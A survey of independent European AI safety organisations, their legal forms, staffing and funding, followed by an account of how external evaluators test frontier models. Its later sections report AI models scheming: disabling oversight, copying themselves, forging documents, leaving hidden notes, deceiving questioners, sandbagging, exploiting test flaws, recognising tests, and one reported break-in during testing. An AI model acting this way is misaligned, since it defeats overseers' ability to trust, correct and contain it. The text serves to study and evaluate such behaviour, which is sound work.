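# Independent AI safety organisations in Europe: evaluators, whistleblower support and policy forums

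## The three roles and how the organisations arose

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially its most capable systems. In Europe, several organisations work on it from outside government and the companies that build those systems. Some test AI models, some advise employees who want to report a danger at their company, and others bring companies, officials and researchers together and propose rules. University centres did much of the early work from 2005, and specialised bodies such as the London evaluator Apollo Research followed from 2023.

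### Frontier models and the case for outside checks

The systems in question are general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data and can then do many different tasks, from summarising a contract to writing software. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts the strength of billions of internal connections until the outputs improve, rather than from instructions written by engineers. Nobody can yet reliably predict from those connections what a model will do in a new situation, so developers learn what it can do largely by testing it after they have built it.

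A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a UK government policy paper, 28 countries and the European Union defined the frontier as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and also included narrower systems with dangerous abilities. Newer models have since overtaken those at the frontier in November 2023, so anyone assessing frontier risk has to keep testing new models.

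*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs. The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. The reviewers treated loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a future risk because they judged that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. They relied on evidence from before December 2025, so their judgement does not take into account the incidents of summer 2026.

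Companies know far more about these models than anyone else. According to Bengio and colleagues, they often keep private the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also run internal systems that are more capable than the ones they offer to the public. Outside scientists cannot close this gap by building a comparable model, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at the recent rate of about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

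Incentives add to the problem. Many of the possible harms fall on people who are neither the company nor its customers, and a company that delays a release for further testing may lose ground to a less cautious rival. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Each company still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate that judgement before release.

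Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. They want to protect their intellectual property, and a model is easier to attack or copy when outsiders know how it works. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe the conflict between the access an evaluator needs and the privacy and security a developer wants to preserve. They add that evaluators need secrecy too, because a test loses much of its value once the company knows the questions.

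Some of the people who make this case have a stake in it. Staff of Apollo Research helped write the international review, as did staff of SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two organisations that work on AI risk policy. Bucknall led one of its chapters. Their account of what companies withhold is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that outsiders would reduce the danger if they had the information. The review calls the evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management limited.

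### Three roles, by the information each moves

An external evaluator tests or assesses a model that it did not build. It produces evidence about what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. This evidence is inherently limited because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

Whistleblower support organisations help employees find a safe and lawful way to disclose what they know about their company. Employees may know what managers knew, which warnings they overruled and whether the company followed its own framework, none of which a test of a model can show. They risk their jobs or a lawsuit if they disclose this in the wrong way. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), for example, offers an anonymous reporting system and advice on protecting one's communications, and promises to take no action without the consent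 of the person concerned.

Policy forums and policy institutes help turn evidence and disclosures into rules. A policy forum is a body or recurring meeting that mainly helps outsiders, companies and governments exchange views or reach agreement. A policy institute mainly produces its own research and advice for decision-makers. Neither can legislate, but they supply drafts and arguments, and sometimes a place for the parties to meet.

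Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. An evaluator can measure that ability. An employee may know that the company shortened the test or released the model despite the result. A policy institute can propose a law requiring companies to run the test and publish the result, and a forum can find out whether companies and governments would accept it.

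The roles describe kinds of work, and one organisation may do more than one. In its first year, Apollo Research ran evaluations and had a governance team that responded to official consultations in the United States and Singapore and approached the EU's AI Office (Apollo Research, 2024). It counts as an evaluator because evaluation is its main product.

### Companies, government institutes and regulators

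AI companies employ their own safety teams, which usually have much deeper access to the models than any outsider. However, the company decides what these teams may publish and whether a model goes on sale. Outside organisations have much less access but are free, at least in principle, to disagree in public. Whistleblowers often belong to a company team and connect it with the outside organisations.

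Government institutes are independent of the companies but belong to the state. The best known in Europe is the UK AI Security Institute (originally the AI Safety Institute), which describes itself as a research organisation within the British government. It tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in cooperation with those companies. It neither approves nor bans models, as the British weekly Eastern Eye points out. Official sources differ on which department it belongs to. Its own website lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page listed the Cabinet Office in June 2026. Institutes of this kind have had an international network since November 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, concentrates on the science of evaluation, according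 to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

The regulator for general-purpose models in the EU is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on them. The Commission can demand information from companies and fine them. External evaluators and the British institute can do neither, and depend on what companies agree to show them.

### Legal forms

The organisations also differ in legal form, which determines who controls them and who may profit from them. A charity has trustees and no shareholders, and its money must serve a public purpose. A German registered association, which has "e.V." after its name, consists of members who elect a board. It can obtain charitable tax status, and must then spend any surplus on its stated purpose.

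A new project often has no legal entity of its own, so a registered non-profit, called a fiscal sponsor, hosts it and receives money on its behalf. Founders can start work within weeks and leave accounts and contracts to the sponsor, but they depend on it while the arrangement lasts. Apollo Research began this way under Rethink Priorities, a research charity. AIWI describes itself, on an undated page, as an independent non-profit project hosted by the German association Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V.

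A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. The form comes from American company law. A PBC can take money from investors and pay them a return, which a charity cannot do. Apollo Research considered both routes at its founding. It thought charging for tests or tools might pay for the work, but it worried about the incentives this would create. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a PBC.

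Other organisations are research centres at universities, which employ their staff and hold their funds. A centre can therefore have worldwide influence but no authority over its own budget, and this proved decisive for one of the oldest European centres.

### From university centres to specialised organisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Its researchers worked on what they called big-picture questions for human civilisation, including the risk that future AI systems would escape human control. By its own account, the institute helped start the fields of AI governance and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It mainly produced papers and books. The Centre for the Governance of AI began there and is now a separate organisation.

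Cambridge followed in 2012. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to found Skype, proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, meaning risk to the survival of the human species. The university announced the plan in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (25 November 2012), before the founders had premises or long-term funding. Price conceded to the university that some of the ideas could seem like science fiction. He thought this was itself a danger because it kept serious researchers away, and he hoped that Cambridge would make the subject more respectable. The centre still exists. A second centre, with a broader interest in the opportunities of AI, opened in October 2016 with ten years of core funding, according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

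The Oxford institute closed on 16 April 2024. It blamed growing administrative obstacles, saying that its faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute also wrote in its final report that more investment in university politics might have prevented the closure.

By then a different kind of organisation, Apollo Research, had appeared. It announced itself on 29 May 2023 with a team of eight researchers and engineers in London. It wanted to examine companies' frontier models to detect any that seem to share their developers' aims while concealing other ones. ARC Evals, a team in California that later became METR, was already testing models for a wider range of dangerous abilities. Apollo Research argued that a second team would be worth having even if it did the same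 work, since two groups with somewhat independent methods are less likely to miss the same thing.

Evaluation became a matter for governments at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) page lists civil society groups as participants alongside governments, companies and researchers. At the summit, Apollo Research demonstrated a language model strategically deceiving its user under pressure. The UK government (2023) announced that on the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies, recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. China had joined the summit's declaration but was absent from this smaller group. Most of the companies were American, but they included Mistral AI of Paris.

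The summit led the British government to set up its institute, which then hired Apollo Research, one of the new independent evaluators, to help build tests for deception.

The other roles developed soon afterwards. The AI Whistleblower Initiative started in early 2024 under the name OAISIS, to support people at the frontier of AI who wanted to raise concerns safely and legally. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties for providers of general-purpose models and a provision on people who report breaches. In 2025 it was followed by a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show they comply. Policy institutes and forums, which had previously dealt mostly with principles and voluntary promises, now had specific legal texts to influence.

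Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Three researchers from the American organisations METR and Redwood Research later worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and published their own analysis at the end of August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) brought the episode to a wide readership.

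## Which organisations there are, and what counts as European

About a dozen independent organisations in Europe work on the safety of advanced AI, most of them in London, Paris, Berlin and Brussels. Europe here means the continent, so it includes the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

### The main organisations

London has the largest group. Apollo Research said in a mid-2026 job advertisement that its team had about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe. It is still an external evaluator, but testing is no longer its first research priority. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) puts first the study of whether and how future models will come to scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals their developer did not intend while appearing to comply. It puts tests of current models second because they cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo Research also offers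 Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents as they write software and can block harmful actions.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a policy institute. *DC Chief of Staff*, a GovAI job advertisement from summer 2026, dates its founding to 2016 at Yale University, before its years at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It moved from Oxford to central London in April 2025. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended that year with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, up from about 30 at the start. Its three-month fellowships for newcomers drew 18,000 applications in 2025 for fewer than 100 places. By its own count, about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. Some fellows would probably have found such work anyway, since GovAI chose them from so many applicants.

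The third London organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a British non-profit policy institute. Its interests extend beyond AI to biosecurity, as shown by its job advertisement *Biosecurity Policy Manager or Senior Biosecurity Policy Manager*, with a deadline in January 2026.

The two Paris organisations, SaferAI and CeSIA, share an origin in EffiSciences, a training organisation started by students from France's four écoles normales supérieures. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, branched off from it. Siméon Campos helped found EffiSciences before he founded SaferAI, according to *Siméon Campos*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy website. Under him, SaferAI developed ratings of how well the leading companies manage risk. He is also a technical expert in the international and European bodies that write industrial standards.

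CeSIA does a wider range of work. *Announcing CeSIA*, from around the end of 2024, describes a team of eight employees who taught courses, advised the French government on setting up a national evaluation institute and contributed to the EU's Code of Practice. They were also building tests for the software that monitors AI models, rather than for the models themselves. A video by a French YouTuber whom CeSIA had advised reached three million views.

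The AI Whistleblower Initiative is in Berlin, as is interface, a digital technology policy institute called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, formerly the International Center for Future Generations, had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025, according to its *CFG Annual Report 2025* (2026). That makes it about as large as Apollo Research, but it also works on biotechnology and other subjects, so its total staff overstates the size of its AI work. The Future Society, which began at Harvard, also has a base in Brussels. The Simon Institute in Geneva helps diplomats and United Nations officials deal with AI, and the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague does technical research.

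In the table, a date in brackets shows when the information held, and a dash marks a missing entry.

| Organisation | Main seat | Founded | Legal form | Main role | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | London | 2023 | PBC (announced January 2026) | External evaluator | About 35 in Europe (mid-2026), 3 in San Francisco (May 2026) |
| GovAI | London | 2016 | US charity with a UK subsidiary (July 2026) | Policy institute | 40 full-time (end of 2025) |
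| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | 2019 | UK non-profit (January 2026) | Policy institute | – |
| SaferAI | Paris | – | Non-profit (2025) | Policy institute that also rates companies | – |
| CeSIA | Paris | 2024 | Non-profit (2025) | Policy advice, research and training | 8 employees (around end of 2024) |
| AI Whistleblower Initiative | Berlin | 2024 | Project hosted by a German association (undated) | Whistleblower support | – |
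| interface | Berlin | 2008 | German association (2025) | Policy institute | – |
| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | – | Non-profit (2025) | Policy institute | 35 full-time equivalents (2025) |
| The Future Society | Brussels | 2014 | US non-profit (2025) | Policy institute | – |
| Simon Institute | Geneva | 2021 | Swiss non-profit (2025) | Policy institute | – |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | Prague | 2022 | University research group (2025) | Technical research | – |

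Apollo Research and GovAI were active in autumn 2026. Apollo Research published a post on testing for scheming on 1 October, and GovAI was taking applications until 22 November for summer 2027 fellowships. The Centre for Future Generations moved into a new Brussels office in January 2026, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was recruiting that month. SaferAI's staff contributed to the 2026 edition of the international safety report. CeSIA's staff figure is nearly two years old, and the team may have changed a good deal since. The entries for interface, The Future Society, the Simon Institute and the Prague group describe them as they stood in 2025.

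### Research groups and networks

The Prague group, at Charles University, studies what happens when many AI systems, people and institutions interact. It is one of the European organisations that neither test companies' models nor bring policymakers together. The group's founder, Jan Kulveit, and several co-authors argued in January 2025 that people could lose control of their future gradually, without any AI system seizing power. States and companies have a reason to look after people's interests because they now depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of these roles, that reason weakens, and it may weaken even if every system does what its owner wants.

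This matters for the rest of the field because testing one model at a time would not detect the process. But the argument is theoretical, and it depends heavily on whether citizens could keep their influence through votes, law and ownership after their labour had lost its value. The paper expresses doubt that they could, since the same economic and political pressures would act on those institutions too.

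The Center on Long-Term Risk is a British charity. Its *Trustees' report* (2024) describes most of its research as an attempt to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Such a conflict might begin, for instance, if rival states let AI systems negotiate for them and the systems learned to make threats and carry them out. A second programme looks for neglected ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. The charity hopes its findings will persuade others to build suitable precautions into AI systems, so it depends on developers to put its ideas into practice.

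The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) connects people who work on AI safety in Europe. A group of researchers and organisers launched it in April 2023 because they thought Europe's researchers were too isolated from one another. It set up a membership database and a map of cities with researchers or local groups, and planned to help independent researchers find funding and an organisation that could formally employ them. Volunteers from several countries ran it at first.

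Researchers on the continent need such a network more than those in London, who can meet at an office or an evening event. Since Britain left the EU, most EU citizens also need a visa to take a job there. Small national groups have begun to fill some of the gaps. Volunteers started AI Safety Bulgaria in 2024 with online courses, and by mid-2025 they were building a group that met in Sofia. These networks may matter most as a way into the field, as EffiSciences was in France. Their effect is hard to measure, because a researcher who finds a job or a collaborator through a network might have found one without it.

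### Testing the word "European"

Several of these organisations have close ties to the United States. Whether they count as European depends on the criterion used: where they are registered, where their staff work, whom they serve, who pays them, or which law applies to them.

GovAI is American by registration. Its parent organisation is a US public charity with a registered office in Newark, Delaware, according to a privacy notice updated on 14 July 2026 (GovAI, 2026). The London organisation is a subsidiary and a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits that has no shareholders. The annual report names five directors of the parent. Toby Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh work at Oxford and Cambridge, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding work at institutions in Washington, and Tasha McCauley is a technology entrepreneur. Ord also sits on the subsidiary's board with two GovAI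 employees.

It is harder to say whether Apollo Research is European. Apollo Research AI Ltd, the company that offers Watcher, is registered in England and Wales and has a London address but a Californian telephone number. Under its terms of service, English law governs customer contracts and only English courts can hear disputes. But the public benefit corporation that Apollo Research announced in January 2026 is probably American, because English law has no such type of company. Apollo Research (2026) did not say where it would be incorporated.

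The country where an organisation is registered is a poor guide to where it belongs, because founders may choose it for reasons that have little to do with where people do the work. They may register in a country because donors can deduct their gifts from tax there, or because investors know its company law.

The location of staff gives a clearer answer. Apollo Research had three people in San Francisco in May 2026 and wanted at least ten there by the end of the year. If it reached ten and kept its 35 in Europe, more than three quarters of the people in those two places would still be in Europe. It also planned to open an office in Washington in June 2026, in response to growing interest from the US government. However, its description of where people work has already changed. *We're hiring*, an undated page, describes most of its staff as based in "London or San Francisco", and a recruitment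 post, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, offers every open position in both cities, so new recruits can shift the balance quickly.

GovAI may change more. In its annual report, it called London its main office and said it was still establishing its Washington office. In the summer 2026 job advertisement, it said the Washington office had launched the previous year, perhaps because it held its first fellowship there in October 2025. By that summer it had six researchers working on US policy, a sizeable number given that its whole research team had 17 people at the end of 2025. It hoped that the Washington staff might grow to dozens over the next few years. The new hire would represent GovAI's leaders in Washington when they could not be there, which suggests that the leaders mostly worked elsewhere.

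Clients are a less useful criterion, because hardly any evaluator would qualify as European. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) named the British government's institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as partners, and reported new partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. Only the British institute is a European public body. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. In *About Apollo*, Apollo Research reports that it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025. An evaluator that wants to test the most capable models has to work with American companies wherever it is based. If it served only European developers, it would have few clients besides Mistral AI.

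The AI Whistleblower Initiative is in a similar position. A German association hosts it, but the employees who might most need its help work for companies headquartered in California. It can support them from Berlin because advice can be given remotely and an anonymous reporting system works across borders. Distance may even be an advantage, since its staff are less likely to share friends and former employers with the managers concerned.

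A London team with American funders is still European, though the funding raises questions about its independence. The field's funding also looks largely American. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700 from the American foundation to Apollo Research, which it had already supported in June 2023. The American venture firm 50Y led the investment round of January 2026. GovAI lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among its main donors.

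The law gives no single answer to which organisations count as European, because different laws apply to different parts of an organisation's work. GovAI is subject to American rules on charities, while both its American parent and its British subsidiary accept duties under British and EU data protection law. The association in Berlin must follow German law in its accounting and spending, but an employee in San Francisco who seeks its help depends mostly on American law for protection against dismissal or a lawsuit.

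The most useful criterion counts an organisation as European if its main office is in Europe and most of its permanent staff work there. By this criterion, Apollo Research was European in mid-2026, and GovAI was European at the end of 2025, the date of its latest full staff figures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is European regardless of the nationality of the people it advises. The classification needs a date because GovAI could stop qualifying if it hires as many people in Washington as it hopes to.

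The criterion also excludes organisations that only hold meetings in Europe. Safe AI Forum, for example, has brought scientists from different countries together in Oxford, Venice and Beijing, and a former participant in a GovAI programme helped to launch it, but it describes itself in *Our mission* as an American non-profit. The Future Society is a closer case because it is registered in the United States but works from both sides of the Atlantic. Its place in the table depends on how many of its people work in Brussels.

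Organisations have not needed a European seat to influence European rules. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the part of the EU's Code of Practice on the most serious risks, although his employer had an American parent and an office outside the EU. Location probably matters more for where organisations direct their attention. Researchers who work near Congress will meet its staff more often than those of the European Parliament, and both Apollo Research and GovAI gave American policy as a reason for opening in Washington. If the largest organisations keep growing there, they may spend less of their time on Europe, even if their registered offices remain in Europe.

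### Organisations outside Europe and the United States

LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, is trying to develop an AI system that explains and predicts without goals of its own. No organisation in the table has taken on this task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, launched LawZero in June 2025 and calls the system Scientist AI. Most companies are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. Scientist AI could estimate how likely an agent's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

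LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. That was more than twice what GovAI spent in 2025, but far less than the cost of training a leading model. Its approach depends on whether a system without goals can judge the plans of a more capable agent, and whether companies would accept the delay and expense of such checks. European evaluators have a more modest aim, but they can apply their methods to the models companies are building now.

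Concordia AI in Beijing has closer ties to Chinese developers than any of the European organisations does. It has published English-language surveys of Chinese AI safety research and policy, which let foreigners follow debates they otherwise could not. In July 2025 it and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with thresholds at which a developer should add safeguards or stop. Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise and says it takes no funding from any government or political group.

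A European organisation could translate Chinese documents, but it would find it much harder to write a framework with a leading Chinese laboratory. European organisations can, however, publicly oppose their own governments and support employees who disclose misconduct, which are both much riskier in China. Because of those risks, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Concordia AI's silence on a subject reflects its own judgement or the limits of what it can safely publish.

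The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers and studies the most serious risks of AI from an African point of view. African countries may suffer from an AI accident or from misuse of a model they had no part in building, and they have had few specialists to represent them when other governments negotiate. The programme is small and relies on philanthropic grants, and there is no frontier developer nearby, nor a regulator with the powers of the EU's AI Office. European organisations are close to both the AI Office in Brussels and the British government's institute, which is their clearest advantage over all three. An argument made in Brussels can end up in rules that American companies have to follow to sell their models in the EU.

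## What an external evaluator does

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, records its answers and actions, and scores them by a rule that another team could apply. In autumn 2026, researchers told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that such tests often fail to predict how a model behaves once people use it. One of them still ranked the results among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

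### Audits, red-teaming and ratings

An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, and may use evaluations as evidence. An evaluation might show that a model can break into a bank's network. An auditor would check whether the company had promised to run that test, had run it before release, and had then done what its own policy required. The result of an audit therefore doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also uses the word "assessment" for a broader judgement that may draw on tests, documents and interviews.

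Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from before February 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways of doing it. In scenario-based probing, experts check whether a model will help with the known steps of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. The work takes so much human effort that testers usually try each scenario only once. If an attack succeeds, it proves that the model can fail in that way but gives little idea of how often it would.

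Red-teaming can also be part of an evaluation. The institute's experts attacked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, and found one pattern of attack that got past its safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI supplied. This red-teaming was an evaluation because it tested specific safeguards against a specific set of requests.

An evaluator rates a company's safety policy by reading what the company has published and scoring it against a list of criteria, without running any tests. SaferAI in Paris produces these ratings. They are easy to confuse with test results because both are given as percentages, but a company with a highly rated policy could still release a dangerous model.

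### Capability, tendency and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do under favourable conditions, for example whether it can find a file hidden on a protected computer. A tendency test, which specialists call a propensity evaluation, measures how often a model does something when it could do otherwise. A safeguard test measures how well a model's filters, monitors and refusals withstand an attacker with given skills and resources.

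A model that is more capable of harmful behaviour can have less tendency towards it. In May 2025, Anthropic published Apollo Research's findings on an early version of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, the report on tests and risks that a company issues with a new model. That version was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two of its predecessors, but it schemed far more readily than any model Apollo Research had studied. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and beat the human comparison group, according to the list of results in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*. A month later, however, Apollo Research described the model's actual rate of sabotage as low.

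Tendencies are the hardest of the three to measure, because they depend so much on the situation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for new evaluators by government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves them out. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for them. Apollo Research works mainly on tendencies, so its figures need more interpretation than a score on a hacking exercise.

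### From threat to decision

An evaluation such as Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) starts from a threat. Here, the threat is that a model might hide a dangerous ability and so escape the safeguards its developer would otherwise have added. The AI Security Institute calls this stage risk modelling and considers it indispensable, because a score can't be used to judge risk until someone has worked out how the ability could lead to harm.

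The evaluator then builds a scenario in which the threat could appear. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 information from which it could infer that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge through further training. A scenario like this needs a control version without that information, because a poor score alone could mean that the model did not know the answers.

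The evaluator then tries to draw out the behaviour or ability under test, a step called elicitation. Evaluators rewrite the instructions, give the model software tools, let it retry, or train it further on similar tasks. When the AI Security Institute raised the amount of text a model could process during a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or word fragments, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest setting, so the result was only a minimum estimate of what the model could do. When evaluators test tendencies, elicitation can exaggerate them, because an instruction to pursue a goal at any cost may itself produce the behaviour being measured.

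Scoring was simple because the questions had right answers. GPT-5.5 answered all of them correctly in two variants of the test and scored 99.6% in a third, so there was little sign of sandbagging. Apollo Research also read the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the runs, compared with none in the control versions. The results of other evaluations depend heavily on the scoring rule. METR, the American evaluator, at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then excluded the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

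An evaluation report should give the model's exact version and settings, the effort spent on elicitation, and the checks for cheating and sandbagging. Evaluators seldom have much time for this work. The AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for a standard set of tests and several weeks for its most thorough ones. In 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra but got four, so it narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

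The company then decides whether to release, change, restrict or retest the model. An evaluator can advise but has no veto. A good result is not a safety certificate, and the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for anyone to declare a system safe based on an independent evaluation.

### The first scheming tests and the advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research became widely known for *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a study it published in December 2024. Apollo tested six frontier models, strongly nudging them to pursue a goal. In the scenarios used for OpenAI's o1, the model learned during the task that its goal conflicted with what the people in charge wanted. It had an opportunity to switch off its oversight, copy itself elsewhere or alter data, and the researchers then asked it what it had done. Several of the six models schemed. This showed that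 they could scheme, but not that they would in ordinary use, where nobody tells a model to put one goal above everything else.

Companies now commission such tests regularly. Apollo Research lists 16 rounds between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. In half of them, it found no substantial increase in scheming or risk over earlier models, or judged the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

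The most alarming results came from the early version of Claude Opus 4, which tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo Research thought none of this would have worked in practice. When questioned about its scheming, the model sometimes deceived the questioner further. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

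Anthropic published this advice in May 2025 with the finished model. It reported that its own staff had seen largely the same behaviour, and traced most of it to a fault that made that version obey harmful instructions too readily. It found that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples containing such instructions, restored them and made several other changes. It objected that most of Apollo Research's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and that some had unrealistic details, such as a firm called SocialMedia Co. Even so, it called the increase in the behaviour over its previous model highly concerning.

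Anthropic therefore acted in line with the advice by fixing the model before releasing it. It is much less certain that the advice was the reason, because Anthropic says it already knew of the problem, and companies do not normally release an early version anyway. The outside findings may have strengthened the case for repairs or led Anthropic to make more of them, but Anthropic does not credit them with either in the system card.

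Repeating the same tests would at least have shown whether the repairs worked. Anthropic had no results from those tests for the final model, and relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the model behaved roughly like others on the market. A contributor to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that the company had not brought Apollo Research back. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic had a plausible explanation for the earlier results and an outside check was the obvious way to confirm it.

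### Training a model not to scheme

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of whether training can remove scheming. They measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

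The researchers then retrained o3 and o4-mini with a method called deliberative alignment. They taught the models a short set of principles and had them reason about these before acting, rather than only punishing bad behaviour. One principle prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. Others required the model to report violations, and to refuse a task and alert a person if it could not comply. The researchers hoped that a model that understood the reasons for the principles would also apply them in new situations.

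To check this, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training tasks and by different methods. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction in both. A few serious failures remained. OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo Research led the evaluations and analysis and built training environments. Apollo thus helped develop the remedy it was testing, which is closer to joint research than to an outside check.

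A second test showed a smaller improvement. OpenAI used conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a program when it had not. Deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warned against comparing the reductions directly because the two tests use different methods. Still, the second test was closer to everyday use, and its result gives some reason to doubt that a thirtyfold improvement would carry over.

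The main difficulty was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers could study its effect because the models sometimes mentioned it in their reasoning. They removed these remarks from some of the reasoning, let the model continue, and found that covert actions became more common. When they inserted remarks about being tested, covert actions became rarer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the reasoning.

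They also found that the anti-scheming training made the models more aware of being tested. Part of the fall to 0.4% may therefore have happened because the models got better at spotting tests, rather than more honest. OpenAI acknowledged this but could not say how large that part was. Ordinary training to improve the models' abilities also raised their awareness, so the problem would have grown even without the anti-scheming training.

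### When the model recognises the test

Later tests suggest that it did. Apollo Research found strong evidence of evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen so far. Evaluators can count the cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model may also suspect one without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of the episodes sampled, even where neither the instructions nor the reasoning mentioned grading.

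Suppose an evaluator runs a test 300 times and sees no bad outcome. If the runs are independent and the true rate of bad outcomes is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of clean runs.

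A rate of 1% still allows 10,000 bad outcomes in a million uses. The evaluator would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million. Small samples also often miss rare behaviour. A model that acted covertly in 0.4% of cases, the rate for o3 after its training, would show no covert actions in 300 runs about 30% of the time.

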